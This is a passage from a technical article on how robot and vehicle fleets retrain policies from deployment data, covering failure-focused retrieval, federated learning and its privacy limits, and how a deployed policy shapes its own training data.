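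Suppose one robot fails to get the lid onto a phone box. An operator marks the failure, and the learner takes the three seconds of recording that end a third of a second before the episode stopped. A frozen copy of the policy's vision network turns each frame into a list of numbers, and the learner adds the joint positions. The learner then searches the whole fleet's successful episodes for stretches with similar images and joint positions. The matching frames must come in the same order, but the successful robot may take up to twice as long over them. The learner keeps the ten best matches and adds a second of recording before and after each, so the policy can learn how the successful robots approached the lid and what they did next.

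The learner then samples those segments more often. Each chunk $i$ has a priority $w_i$, which starts at 0.5 and changes after each failure:

$$w_i \leftarrow 0.88\,w_i + o_i$$

where $o_i$ is the fraction of the chunk that lies inside a retrieved segment. After one failed lid, a chunk showing a good lid placement goes to 1.44, while one showing the manual going into the box falls to 0.44. The learner now picks the lid chunk about three times as often. If ten failures in a row led to the same chunk, it would pick it about 44 times as often. Once the policy stops failing at lids, the priority fades.

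*Learning from Fleet Experience* supports this with a simplified model in which a task consists of independent stages. If stage $k$ fails with probability $\phi_k$, the chance of completing the whole task is

$$J = \prod_k (1 - \phi_k)$$

In this model, training on a successful example of stage $k$ raises $J$ in proportion to $\phi_k^2$. An example from a stage that fails 20% of the time therefore raises $J$ 16 times as much as one from a stage that fails 5% of the time. This result holds for a single small training step. It assumes that getting better at lids doesn't make the robot worse at cables, and that the search gives more weight to the stages that fail more.

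The last assumption could be wrong in some cases, because the search looks only at the final seconds of a failed episode. If a robot places a manual badly and the lid won't close a minute later, the search will retrieve examples of closing lids instead of placing manuals.

### Results and their limits

The researchers tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had not supplied any training data. With the largest fleets, the average success rate rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. On every task, the policies from the smallest fleets did worse than the policy they started from.

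| Task | Starting policy | Smallest fleet | Largest fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 98.3% | 96.7% (4 robots) | 99.2% (16 robots) |
| Folding clothes | 85.8% | 83.3% (4 robots) | 98.3% (16 robots) |
| Charging a phone | 60.0% | 40.0% (2 robots) | 97.5% (16 robots) |
| Assembling a stool | 81.7% | 75.0% (8 robots) | 93.3% (32 robots) |
| Packing a phone | 79.2% | 50.8% (4 robots) | 98.3% (96 robots) |

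Nearly half of the average gain comes from the phone-charging task. The 98.3% success rate for packing is based on 118 successes in 120 attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 94% to 99.5%. At 24 episodes a minute, even a 2% failure rate would mean about 29 failed boxes an hour.

CEL also beat people controlling the robots remotely, who packed the phone correctly in 75% of attempts. The six operators' results varied widely. One succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts and two succeeded in 19, so the policy was far better than the weakest operator and about level with the best.

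CEL's average was 11.5 percentage points higher than RECAP's, but the two methods were not tested under equal conditions. The researchers gave RECAP only one round of training, although the method normally uses several. For phone packing, RECAP learned from 978 episodes left over from HG-DAgger and 458 new ones, while the largest CEL fleet collected 9,834. RECAP reached 75.0% on this task, below the starting policy's 79.2%. CEL reached 86.7% with only 16 robots, so it may well be the better method here, but a fair test would give both methods the same robots for the same number of hours.

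### Settings that made the policy worse

The researchers also changed one part of CEL at a time, using phone packing with 16 robots, where the full method succeeded 86.7% of the time. Without retrieval, the learner copied all stored successes equally often, and the success rate fell to 64.2%, 15 percentage points below the starting policy. With retrieval but without the extra second on either side of each retrieved segment, it fell to 57.5%.

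The timing of updates also mattered, and more frequent updates weren't always better. Sending new weights to the robots every 500 training steps gave the 86.7%. Updating every 1,500 steps gave 80.0%, and updating every 100 steps gave 75.0%, again below the starting policy. *Learning from Fleet Experience* suggests that very frequent updates leave too little experience from each version. These results don't show that SOP's 25 steps or LWD's 50 were too few, because the three systems use different training methods and their steps take different amounts of time.

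Success was similarly sensitive to the priority formula. It fell from 86.7% to 70.8% when priorities faded faster, with a setting of 0.80 instead of 0.88. Slower fading, at 0.95, gave 82.5%, but 120 attempts per setting are too few to distinguish that from 86.7%. An operator using this method on a new task would have to find suitable settings again, and several plausible choices could make the fleet perform worse.

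### What a larger fleet adds

CEL's success rate on phone packing rose with fleet size, from 50.8% with 4 robots to 70.8% with 8, 86.7% with 16, 92.5% with 32, 95.0% with 64 and 98.3% with 96. A fleet needed somewhere between 8 and 16 robots before learning helped, probably because a small fleet doesn't collect enough varied successes, so the examples retrieved for a failure don't show how to avoid it.

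Each robot worked for the same length of time in every test, so a larger fleet also collected more data. The experiment can't show whether 8 robots working twelve times as long would have matched the 96. They might not have, because even robots of the same model differ. During the 96-robot run, two robots succeeded in most of their episodes and two others failed in most of theirs.

SOP's test of fleet size is smaller but measures speed directly. On groceries, one robot took 173.6 minutes to reach 80% success, two took 126.5 minutes and four took 71.7 minutes. Four robots were only 2.4 times as fast as one, although *SOP* calls the speedup near-linear. They also used more total robot time to reach the target, 4.8 robot-hours against 2.9, and probably needed more human attention. After three hours, the four robots had a better policy, with 92.5% success against 80.5% for one robot.

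HG-DAgger gained less from additional robots. In CEL's tests on stool assembly, corrections from one robot reduced success from 63.3% to 1.7%, perhaps because the policy adapted to that robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Success rose to 80.0% with four robots, was no higher with eight, and fell back to 63.3% with sixteen, possibly because people could not properly watch and correct so many robots. If so, a company that relies on corrections would have to hire operators as fast as it adds robots. CEL needs fewer people skilled enough to take over, but in these experiments somebody still had to judge every episode and put the phone back.

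## Learning across a fleet without pooling the raw data

Tesla, Waymo and AgiBot all retrain their policies on recordings that machines send to a central learner. Sending recordings is harder to justify when a robot films the inside of somebody's home, or when a factory doesn't want outsiders to see how it assembles a product. In federated learning, each machine trains its own copy of the policy on its own recordings and sends the model changes, not the raw data, to a server. The server combines the changes and sends the updated policy back to all the machines.

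McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They were writing about mobile phones, whose data are often private, too large to upload, or both. "Decentralized" in the title refers to the data, and the method still needs a server.

In fully decentralized learning, machines exchange models with their neighbours instead of with a server. *Decentralized Federated Learning* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2021) analyses a version in which each machine alternates between several training steps and several exchanges. More exchanges bring the models closer together but use more communication. Until the models match, the machines run different policies, so an operator has no single version to test before a release.

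### Federated averaging

The standard way to merge the copies is a weighted average:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{n_i}{n}\, w_i$$

Here $w_i$ are the weights of machine $i$ after local training, $n_i$ is the number of examples it trained on, and $n$ is the total over all machines.

Suppose three cars start from a policy in which one weight is 0.40. One car has 6,000 clips of city driving, and local training moves the weight to 0.50. Another has 3,000 clips, and the weight stays at 0.40. The last has 1,000 clips, all on snow, and the weight rises to 0.90. The server computes

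$$0.6 \times 0.50 + 0.3 \times 0.40 + 0.1 \times 0.90 = 0.51$$

and does the same for every other weight. If the snow car loses its connection before it uploads, the server averages the other two and gets 0.47. A central learner could see that snow is rare and sample those clips more often. In federated averaging, the server knows only that the car had 1,000 examples.

Averaging loses nothing if each machine takes a single training step. Write $F_i$ for the average error on machine $i$'s data and $\eta$ for the step size. Each machine then arrives at $w_i = w - \eta \nabla F_i(w)$, and the weighted average is

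$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta \nabla \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{n_i}{n} F_i(w)$$

If machines start from the same weights and each takes one gradient step on its own data, averaging their new weights in proportion to how much data each holds gives the same result as one step on the pooled data. But sending weights after every step is slow, so machines normally take many steps between uploads. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication this way. The drawback is client drift, in which each machine's copy of the model moves towards what suits its own data.

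For example, suppose two robots have equal amounts of data and their models have only one weight, the height at which they grip a carton. One handles rough cartons, and its error is $(h-10)^2$, which is lowest at 10 cm. The other handles slippery cartons, and its error is $9(h-4)^2$, which is lowest at 4 cm and rises faster away from that height. If each robot trains until its own error is lowest, averaging their weights gives 7 cm, while training on the pooled data would give 4.6 cm. The error on slippery cartons is 25 times higher at 7 cm than at 4.6 cm.

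### What strains the method in a fleet

Machines in a fleet see different roads and homes, which can make federated learning much less effective. In *ForgeVLA*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided simulated manipulation tasks among ten clients, the participants in federated learning. When each client had data for only one task, federated averaging produced a policy that succeeded 0.8% of the time. The success rate rose to 17.6% with three tasks per client and 93.2% with ten.

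A common remedy, FedProx, penalises each client for moving far from the shared model. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, it cut the success rate from 28.0% to 11.2% at its mildest setting and to 4.2% at its strongest. They attribute the drop to a collapse in how the policy represents tasks, which leaves it less able to tell instructions apart. They argue that client drift isn't the cause because the collapse also happens with one local step per round. But each of their steps is a pass over the local data, which can contain many updates, so drift may still be part of the cause.

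More local training can also hurt. In *FLAME*, Bou Betran, Longhini and colleagues (2025) simulated 400 clients and picked 20 at random for each round. On a block-pushing task, success peaked at 25 local passes per round and fell with more. The standard method closed a box in 84% of attempts but never fitted an object onto a peg or scooped one up with a spatula. *FLAME* doesn't include a policy trained on pooled data for comparison, so the small networks and 64-pixel images may have caused those failures, rather than the lack of pooling.

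*FLAME*'s random sampling is a mild test of unreliable links, because machines don't drop out at random. Cars without a signal are more likely to be on remote roads, where the rest of the fleet has collected the least data.

Large policies also take a lot of bandwidth to send. *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Duan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports 7.24 gigabytes per upload for one such model, π0.5. Training only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen policy, cut this to 0.24 gigabytes. The adapter version lagged about 20 rounds behind but reached the same success rate by round 100.

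### Why averaging two equivalent networks can fail

The hidden units in a neural network have no fixed order. Swapping two units along with their connections reorders the network's weights without changing its behaviour. Two robots that train separately can therefore learn the same skill with their units in different orders.

Suppose a tiny network decides how far to lower a grip. One unit detects slippery cartons and lowers the grip by 2 cm, and the other detects dented cartons and raises it by 1 cm. Robots A and B have these units in opposite orders:

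$$W_A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},\; v_A = (2, -1) \qquad W_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},\; v_B = (-1, 2)$$

Each row of $W$ shows which kind of carton a unit responds to, and $v$ shows how far each unit lowers the grip. Averaging makes every entry of $W$ and $v$ equal to 0.5. The merged network lowers the grip by 0.5 cm for both kinds of carton, which is wrong for both, although A and B agreed completely.

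Policy merging reorders the units in each robot's neural network before averaging the networks. *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which the server first averages all the networks. Each robot then uses its own recordings to search for an order of its units that keeps errors low when its network is blended with the average. The search allows partial matches between units at first, then rounds them to one-to-one matches. The server averages the reordered networks, and the process repeats. In simulation, the merged policy did well on nearly all of 50 manipulation tasks, although training on pooled data remained the upper limit on performance.

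The ordering problem should matter less in federated averaging, because every machine starts each round from the same weights and training is unlikely to reorder the units. But adapters have a related problem. The usual kind stores its change to a weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices, and averaging the factors separately gives the wrong product. For example, 2 × 3 and 4 × 1 average 5, but the averaged factors give 3 × 2 = 6. *RoboFL* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines the complete products.

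### Results on robot arms

*RoboFL* also keeps the clients' skills separate by storing each client's adapter individually on the server. The server trains a router, a small network that decides how much each adapter contributes at any moment. In *FedVLA* (Miao, Chang and colleagues, 2025), clients instead share only the middle part of the policy and keep their own input and output parts. The server gives more weight to clients whose policies activate similar components.

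| Test | Pooled data | Federated averaging | Study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues, real arm | 63.4% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Zhou and colleagues, simulated goals | 75.8% | 28.8% | 55.2% |
| Zhou and colleagues, simulated objects | 98.8% | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 50 simulated tasks | 81.6% | 78.9% | 83.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 8 simulated tasks | 52.8% | not reported | 41.3% |
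| Zhang and colleagues, real arm | 46.9% | not reported | 59.2% |
| Duan and colleagues, π0.5, simulated | 97.0% | 97.5% | none |
| Duan and colleagues, SmolVLA, simulated | 90.0% | 75.3% | none |
| Duan and colleagues, π0.5, two real sites | 70.8% | 55.0% | none |
| Duan and colleagues, π0.5, three real sites | 67.8% | 43.3% | none |

The contrast between π0.5 and SmolVLA fits Duan and colleagues' explanation that averaging works as long as the copies stay close to a strong starting point. π0.5 was pretrained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, compared with roughly 100 hours for SmolVLA. The two models also differ in size and design, so pretraining may not fully explain the contrast.

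On physical arms, even π0.5 no longer did as well with federated training as with pooled training. Duan and colleagues used the same model of arm at every site, but the recorded wrist angles at two of the sites were about 102 degrees apart and did not overlap, which they attribute mainly to calibration. The federated policy usually reached the right cube but couldn't grasp it firmly or stack it precisely. The pooled policy learned from the same mismatched arms and did better, perhaps because it trained on all the sites together and could learn to recognise each one from its camera images. An operator could probably close part of this gap by calibrating the arms the same way before training.

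Miao and colleagues nearly matched pooling, but each client had one task and kept part of its own policy, so the method produced four personal policies instead of one that could go to a new robot. When Duan and colleagues tried a similar split, the shared part scored 0% without the clients' own parts. Miao and colleagues' result also needs independent confirmation. Zhou and colleagues never got above 2.2% with a community reimplementation of the basic method, although it used a much smaller model than their own.

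Zhang and colleagues' federated policy outperformed the policy trained on pooled data on the real robot arm, but it is hard to attribute the gain to federation. Their server also trained on its own data, and their final policy had four adapters and a router, while the pooled policy seems to have had only one adapter.

The pooled baselines aren't always strong either. In Zhou and colleagues' goal tests, federated averaging reached 93.2% when every client had all the tasks, compared with 75.8% for the policy trained on pooled data. The pooled policy was therefore probably undertrained, and federation may hurt performance in that test more than the table shows.

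The arms in these studies all learned by imitating demonstrations. None of the studies tested federated learning on a robot's own failures, which were the source of much of the improvement in AgiBot's fleets. CEL's method would be hard to federate because its search requires the whole fleet's recordings in one place.

### Connected vehicles

Research on cars has mostly concerned perception rather than driving. *Argos* (2025) describes cars that learn to detect traffic signs through decentralized exchange, and reports higher accuracy than with central training. *Enabling Federated Object Detection for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reaches the more cautious conclusion that real deployment requires balancing detection performance against limited hardware and varied surroundings.

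AECC's *Distributed Battery Electric Vehicle (BEV) Range Estimation via Personalized Federated Learning* (2024) tested personalized federated learning on radio-controlled cars on an indoor course rather than on road vehicles. Each car carried a small computer.

NVIDIA's *Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training* describes the system closest to routine use. At the time, it had been in production for over a year and about 30 data scientists were using it. The system trains driving models on data from several countries without moving the recordings across borders. It passes one model from site to site in turn instead of averaging copies. The participants are a few sites with massive datasets, so the recordings have presumably already left the cars. No carmaker appears to have documented federated training of a driving policy on customers' vehicles, and most federated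 projects in transport are still pilots.

### What model changes reveal

Keeping recordings on the machine doesn't by itself keep their contents private. Suppose a network's first layer computes $z = w \cdot x + b$ from an image $x$, and the machine sends the gradients from one training example. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial z}\, x, \qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial b} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial z}$$

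so dividing one by the other gives the image. If two pixels have values 0.2 and 0.9 and the error signal is 0.5, the machine sends 0.10 and 0.45 for the weights and 0.5 for $b$. The server divides and recovers both pixels exactly.

A real update mixes many images over hundreds of steps, which makes recovering them much harder. But Zhou and colleagues cite attacks that recovered training data from unprotected updates, and Zhang and colleagues state that they do not claim a formal privacy guarantee for their system.

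Some methods also send extra information. In Zhou and colleagues' design, each client uploads a summary of the policy's internal state for every task it performs, which reveals those tasks to the server. If a home robot uploaded a summary for sorting pills, one of Miao and colleagues' test tasks, it would reveal something about a resident's health even without sending any pictures.

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server. Each pair of machines agrees on a random number, which one adds to its contribution and the other subtracts. In the example of the three cars, the weighted contributions were 0.30 for the city car, 0.12 for the second car and 0.09 for the snow car. Suppose the city car adds 5 and the second car subtracts it, the second car adds 7 and the snow car subtracts it, and the snow car adds 2 and the city car subtracts it. The server receives 3.30, 2.12 and −4.91,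 which look meaningless separately but still add up to 0.51. If a car drops out, the random numbers it shared with the others no longer cancel, so a practical system needs a way to recover them.

Revealing only the total of all sites' contributions gives weak protection when the group is very small. With only two sites, either one can subtract its own contribution from the total to get the other's. Differential privacy, which limits each contribution and adds random noise, gives a formal privacy guarantee even with two sites, but it usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

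Secure aggregation also hides bad contributions. If the snow car's camera is misaligned, or a malicious participant sends a corrupted update, the server receives only a slightly odd total. The technique conflicts with the methods that outperform plain averaging, too. *RoboFL* stores each client's adapter separately, *FedVLA* compares clients with one another, and *ForgeVLA* adjusts the total to fit each client's update. Zhou and colleagues say existing privacy techniques are fully compatible with their system, but a server that receives only the sum couldn't make that adjustment.

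### The trade against central pooling

How much bandwidth federation saves depends on how much data the machines would otherwise upload. Wang, Zhang and colleagues contrasted terabytes of raw data a day with megabytes of weights, but their policies were small and fleets rarely upload everything. A Tesla clip is about 1.5 gigabytes, so a car whose triggers chose five clips between rounds would send roughly as much data as one full copy of π0.5. Over 100 rounds, full copies would total 724 gigabytes per machine, as much as about 460 of AgiBot's phone-packing episodes. Adapters would total 24 gigabytes, or about 15 episodes. Federation therefore saves the most bandwidth when the updates are small and each machine learns from a lot of data between uploads.

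In federated learning, an operator cannot look at the recordings or even their labels. Engineers therefore cannot correct a label, delete a faulty camera's clips or turn a failure into a test for the next version, as they could with pooled recordings. In Zhou and colleagues' system, each client uses a classifier to guess which instruction each recording belongs to. The classifier was right 98% of the time when its developers trained it on most of the data, but only 77% of the time when they used one example per task, and nobody at the server could see which guesses were wrong.

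If version 8 drops more cartons than version 7, the engineers can't search the training recordings for the cause. They can still test the new policy before release, but only with the recordings and simulations they already have, which may not include the homes or roads whose data changed it.

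## How a deployed policy shapes the data that retrains it

Even an operator who can inspect every recording sees only the situations that the current policy led the fleet into. Each training set is therefore partly a product of the policy it is meant to improve. For a situation $s$, its share $q_k(s)$ of the data for the next version is proportional to three factors:

$$q_k(s) \propto m_k(s)\; r_k(s)\; f_k(s)$$

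Here $m_k(s)$ is how often the fleet meets situation $s$ while running version $k$, $r_k(s)$ is the chance that a machine records and uploads it, and $f_k(s)$ is the chance that the recording passes the learner's filter. All three can change with the policy, and if any is zero, the situation disappears from the training set.

A deployed policy shapes its retraining data in four ways. Small errors can carry the machine into situations its training data didn't cover. Keeping only successful runs removes many of the hard cases. Situations that the machine or its user avoids produce no data. And people start to behave differently around a machine as they get used to it.

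### Errors that lead to unfamiliar situations

Suppose that shelving a carton takes 100 movements, and that a policy trained on human demonstrations gets one movement in 1,000 wrong in situations the demonstrations cover. If the policy always recovered immediately, it would average 0.1 wrong movements per carton. But demonstrations rarely show a carton slipping, so the policy may not have learned how to recover when one does. If every movement after the first mistake is also wrong, the average is about 4.9.

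Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, express the worst case as a bound:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

$J$ is the total cost of an episode with $T$ steps, $\pi^*$ is the expert, and $\varepsilon$ is the policy's error rate in situations the expert visits. Doubling a task's length can quadruple the extra cost.

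Their remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), lets the policy act and asks the expert for the right action in each situation it reaches. The learner adds the answers to all earlier data, retrains and repeats. If $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the policy's own situations, the bound becomes

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert acts from then on. For a dropped plastic bottle $u$ is small, because the expert can pick it up. If a mistake ruins the rest of the episode, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and DAgger's bound is no better than the first one.

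A working fleet provides the situations that DAgger needs, but usually not the expert actions to go with them. Even with HG-DAgger, people supply actions only after they take over, so the learner gets no correction for bad movements that people let pass.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, ask when a fleet could do without those answers. They give the example of a car learning to stop at a yellow light. In the recordings, a driver who is braking nearly always keeps braking, so the policy learns to predict braking from its own last action. Once it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

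- **Easy:** the policy is able to copy the expert exactly, so enough demonstrations remove the error.
- **Goldilocks:** the policy can't copy the expert exactly, but the expert sometimes visits every situation the policy will reach. If the policy is at most $C$ times as likely as the expert to be in any of them, plain copying costs at most $TCu\varepsilon$ extra. An accurate simulator and stored demonstrations can remove the factor $C$ without new answers from the expert.
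- **Hard:** the policy can't copy the expert exactly, and the expert never visits some of the situations it reaches. Good performance then requires asking the expert again.

For example, if cartons slip in one of every 1,000 moments of an expert's work and one of every 50 of the policy's, $C$ is at least 20. Spencer and colleagues speculate that the Goldilocks regime is common in practice. A fleet is more likely to be in it if its demonstrators often made mistakes and recovered, which is a reason to keep those demonstrations.

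### What a success filter removes

Suppose a fleet attempts 1,000 episodes. Of these, 800 are easy and succeed 95% of the time, and 200 are hard and succeed 40% of the time. A learner that keeps only successes gets 760 easy episodes and 80 hard ones. The hard share of its data is

$$\frac{80}{760 + 80} = 9.5\%$$

although hard cases were 20% of the work. They also make up 120 of the 160 failures, or 75%. The 80 successes are probably the mildest of the hard cases, too.

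Real policies can be just as uneven. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that succeeded 86% of the time overall, with 95% of its failures coming from 25% of the starting positions. If all positions were equally likely, it succeeded about 47% of the time from those positions and 99% of the time from the rest.

The bias doesn't have to grow from round to round, because shops keep supplying hard cartons whatever the policy does. If retraining raises the success rate on hard cartons to 60%, their share of the next set of successes rises to 13.6%. If the rate drops to 30% because the policy trained on so few of them, their share falls to 7.3%.

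A statistical correction is to weight each success by one divided by the success rate for its kind of case. Each hard success then counts 2.5 times and each easy one about 1.05 times, which restores hard cases to their original 20% share. This requires knowing which cases are hard. It also becomes less reliable as success gets rarer. At a 2% success rate, each success counts 50 times, so one lucky or wrongly labelled episode has a large effect.

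Prioritising segments near failures goes further than restoring the original mix. In CEL, the method from *Learning from Fleet Experience*, each failure makes the learner train more often on similar parts of successful episodes. If every failure retrieves only successes of its own kind, 75% of the added priority goes to hard cases, and their share of training moves from 9.5% towards 75%. New successes slow this shift because they all start with the same priority. If the robots then got worse at easy cartons, those cartons would make up more of the failures, and priority would shift back towards them.

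Another option is to try again from the same start. In *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies*, Grislain, Kappel and colleagues (2026) run several simulated attempts from each starting situation and keep the first success. If each attempt has a 40% chance of success, five independent attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success, and the hard share in the example recovers to 18.7%. In a shop, somebody would have to put the carton back before each retry.

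### Situations that nobody records

None of these corrections works when there are no successes. Shop staff who have watched a robot drop tall cartons may start shelving them by hand. If they took over all the hard cases in the example, the fleet's success rate would rise from 84% to 95% without any change to the policy, and the operator would lose the data needed to improve it. Drivers who take over before a difficult junction have the same effect on a car fleet.

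A policy can also learn on its own to avoid a good action after a few bad results. Suppose a new grip works 90% of the time and the old one 80%. The robots try the new grip five times, and the learner drops it if it succeeds less than 80% of the time. There is an 8% chance that the new grip fails at least twice and is dropped. The robots then stop using the better grip, so they never record the successes that would have corrected the mistake. If the learner overrates a grip instead, the robots keep using it, and its failures show up in the data.

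### When people adapt to the machine

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study models that change what they predict. In their example, a bank predicts that a customer may default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from using the model, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for its error on an example $z$. Repeated retraining is then

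$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

A model $\theta_{PS}$ is performatively stable if it is already the best model for the data it produces:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

Retraining a stable model returns the same model.

For example, a hospital delivery robot might predict how far people in a corridor will step aside, and drive closer to them when the predicted distance is larger. Suppose people step aside by 20 cm plus half the predicted distance. If the model predicts 20 cm, the robot records 30 cm. After retraining, the model predicts 30 cm and the robot records 35 cm. The next round gives 37.5 cm, and the process settles at 40 cm. The prediction is then correct, but people step aside twice as far as they would if the robot predicted 0 cm. Training doesn't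 penalize this because it scores only the accuracy of the prediction.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the data's sensitivity, which is how far their distribution can move when the parameters change by one unit. The loss must curve upwards by at least $\gamma$ everywhere, and $\beta$ limits how quickly its gradient changes. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. In the corridor, with squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, so the distance halves each round. If people moved by 20 cm plus 1.2 times the prediction, the prediction would grow each round until they reached the wall.

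Retraining can also make a model's predictions alternate forever. Suppose a model predicts that a side street will be clear, so a large fleet of cars takes it and causes a jam. The retrained model predicts a jam, the cars stay away, and the street is clear again.

Robot fleets don't meet most of the theorem's assumptions. The loss of a policy with billions of weights doesn't curve upwards everywhere, and Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge without that property. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) comes closer to real systems by assuming that the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its weights, but it covers classifiers rather than policies that act over many steps.

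The theorem also assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution of data, but people may treat a robot differently after living with it for a year, even if its software hasn't changed. Another assumption is that small changes to the policy cause only small changes in the data. However, a slightly changed policy could cause a robot to break one jar, which could lead a shop to switch it off. The guarantee for limited data requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of measurements in each example, and a camera image contains many thousands of measurements.

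An operator therefore can't calculate whether a fleet's retraining will settle on a stable policy, but could still test for changed behaviour by reinstalling an old release on a few machines. If the new recordings differ from those collected with the same release in the same places a year earlier, the people or the surroundings have changed.

### Experiments with repeated self-training

When a policy retrains on its own successes, the gains often stop early. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) ran 20 rounds of 20 attempts each, keeping the original demonstrations and every success for training. The success rate rose at first and then levelled off, though 400 attempts may have been too few to show slower progress.

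Retraining a policy on its own attempts does not always produce a measurable gain. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) tested robots playing chess. One policy, trained on 1,000 demonstrations, succeeded in 32% of its attempts, and another, trained on 10,000, succeeded in 60%. The researchers doubled each dataset by adding the policy's own attempts, then retrained. No variant beat plain imitation by more than the evaluation noise, and including failed attempts labelled as failures brought no measurable benefit. The experiment covered only one round of retraining, which added only about 320 successful attempts in the smaller test.

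Self-collected successes can even make a policy worse. When Ankile and colleagues added them to human data in a simulated nut-placing task, the success rate fell from 85.7% to 82.4%. The 95% interval for the drop runs from 0.2 to 6.5 percentage points, so the true effect may be tiny.

Other experiments kept improving:

- *Reverse to Advance* (2026), which starts hard tasks from reversed demonstrations of easy ones, raised average success on four real tasks from 40% to 70% over four rounds.
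- *Value from Observations* (2025) ran 20 rounds of 1,000 episodes on standard benchmarks, starting from poor data, and three of the tasks had not levelled off by the end.
- *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) kept success above 98% through a second round in simulation, with a language-model agent helping the policy. The second round mainly made the system faster and cheaper.

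Two of these methods supplemented the policy's own attempts with something else, such as reversed demonstrations or an agent's help. *CoachSI* (2026) tests the value of such help more directly. It found that policies stall on long tasks and almost never recover by themselves, so it uses a vision-language model to coach the robot by telling it the next step. Training on coached successes raised unassisted success from 47.4% to 59.3%. Training on the same amount of self-collected success data also helped, but success reached only about 52%, 7.3 percentage points lower than with coaching.

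These robot results show plateaus and some declines, but not the collapse that researchers have found in models that generate text or images. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) explains that a language model trained repeatedly on only its own output eventually produces a single outcome. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) reports language models that improved on their target measure and then collapsed, losing other abilities along the way.

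Robots have some protection because their recordings show real cartons and real results, even when the policy chose the movement. But the variety of movements can still shrink. A policy that has only one grip left will score well until a carton arrives that needs a different one. Most of these experiments measured average success on a fixed set of tasks, which would not reveal that loss.

### How much deployment data is worth

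The argument for field data follows from DAgger. *SOP* argues that policies trained on fixed demonstrations drift into situations those demonstrations don't cover, while a working fleet records the failures that need correcting. More robots in more places also collect more varied data. Collecting this data doesn't have to stop useful work. In Ankile and colleagues' real-robot experiments, the robot and its human supervisor together completed 98% of 1,009 collection episodes.

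The essay *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* argues the opposite. Customers need success rates of roughly 97% to 99.9%, and the easiest way to reach those rates is to restrict the task. A robot that inserts the same part in the same fixture all day then records little that helps with any other task, and useful failures become rare. The essay's example is a nut-inserting task at Xiaomi, where the success rate took about four months to rise from 90.2% to 98%.

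Suppose 50 robots attempt 20,000 episodes a day, one fault causes a tenth of all failures, and engineers want 200 examples of it. At 98% success, the fleet fails 400 times a day, 40 of them from this fault, so collecting the examples takes five days. At 99.9%, it fails 20 times a day, two of them from this fault, and collection takes 100 days. A fleet 20 times larger would bring that back to five days, so the falling returns depend partly on fleet size.

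The two sides mostly judge different goals. *SOP* is about improving at tasks a fleet already does, and its results support that. The essay is mainly about general ability, where repetition helps less. It accepts that homes keep supplying new situations, and that driving is valuable enough to justify collecting data on one task almost endlessly. It also cites the human supervisors of Tesla's robotaxis in Austin as a sign that driving data alone was not enough. That example is weaker now because Tesla had driverless robotaxis there by June 2026, though this doesn't show how much of the progress came from customers' data.

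Because packaging and shelves keep changing, the supermarket robots would probably benefit from new field data for years. A robot in a fixed factory cell might need little more data after its first few months.

### Keeping the data broad

Keeping old data is the simplest protection. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) notes that collapse tends to occur when training lacks enough natural data. Suppose demonstrators used a certain grip in 1% of recordings and the policy has stopped using it. If the original recordings make up 30% of the new training set, the grip still appears in 0.3% of the set. DAgger keeps all its data for a similar reason. Grislain and colleagues note that retraining from scratch on all the data takes longer each round, while training only on the latest round is faster but risks forgetting. Old recordings can also mislead, because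 they show how people behaved before they got used to the robots.

A policy can also learn from failures. *Learning from Failure* (2026) uses one learned model to predict the results of actions and another to judge them, and turns the actions that led to failure into corrected training targets. Those targets are predictions, so the policy learns any errors the two models make.

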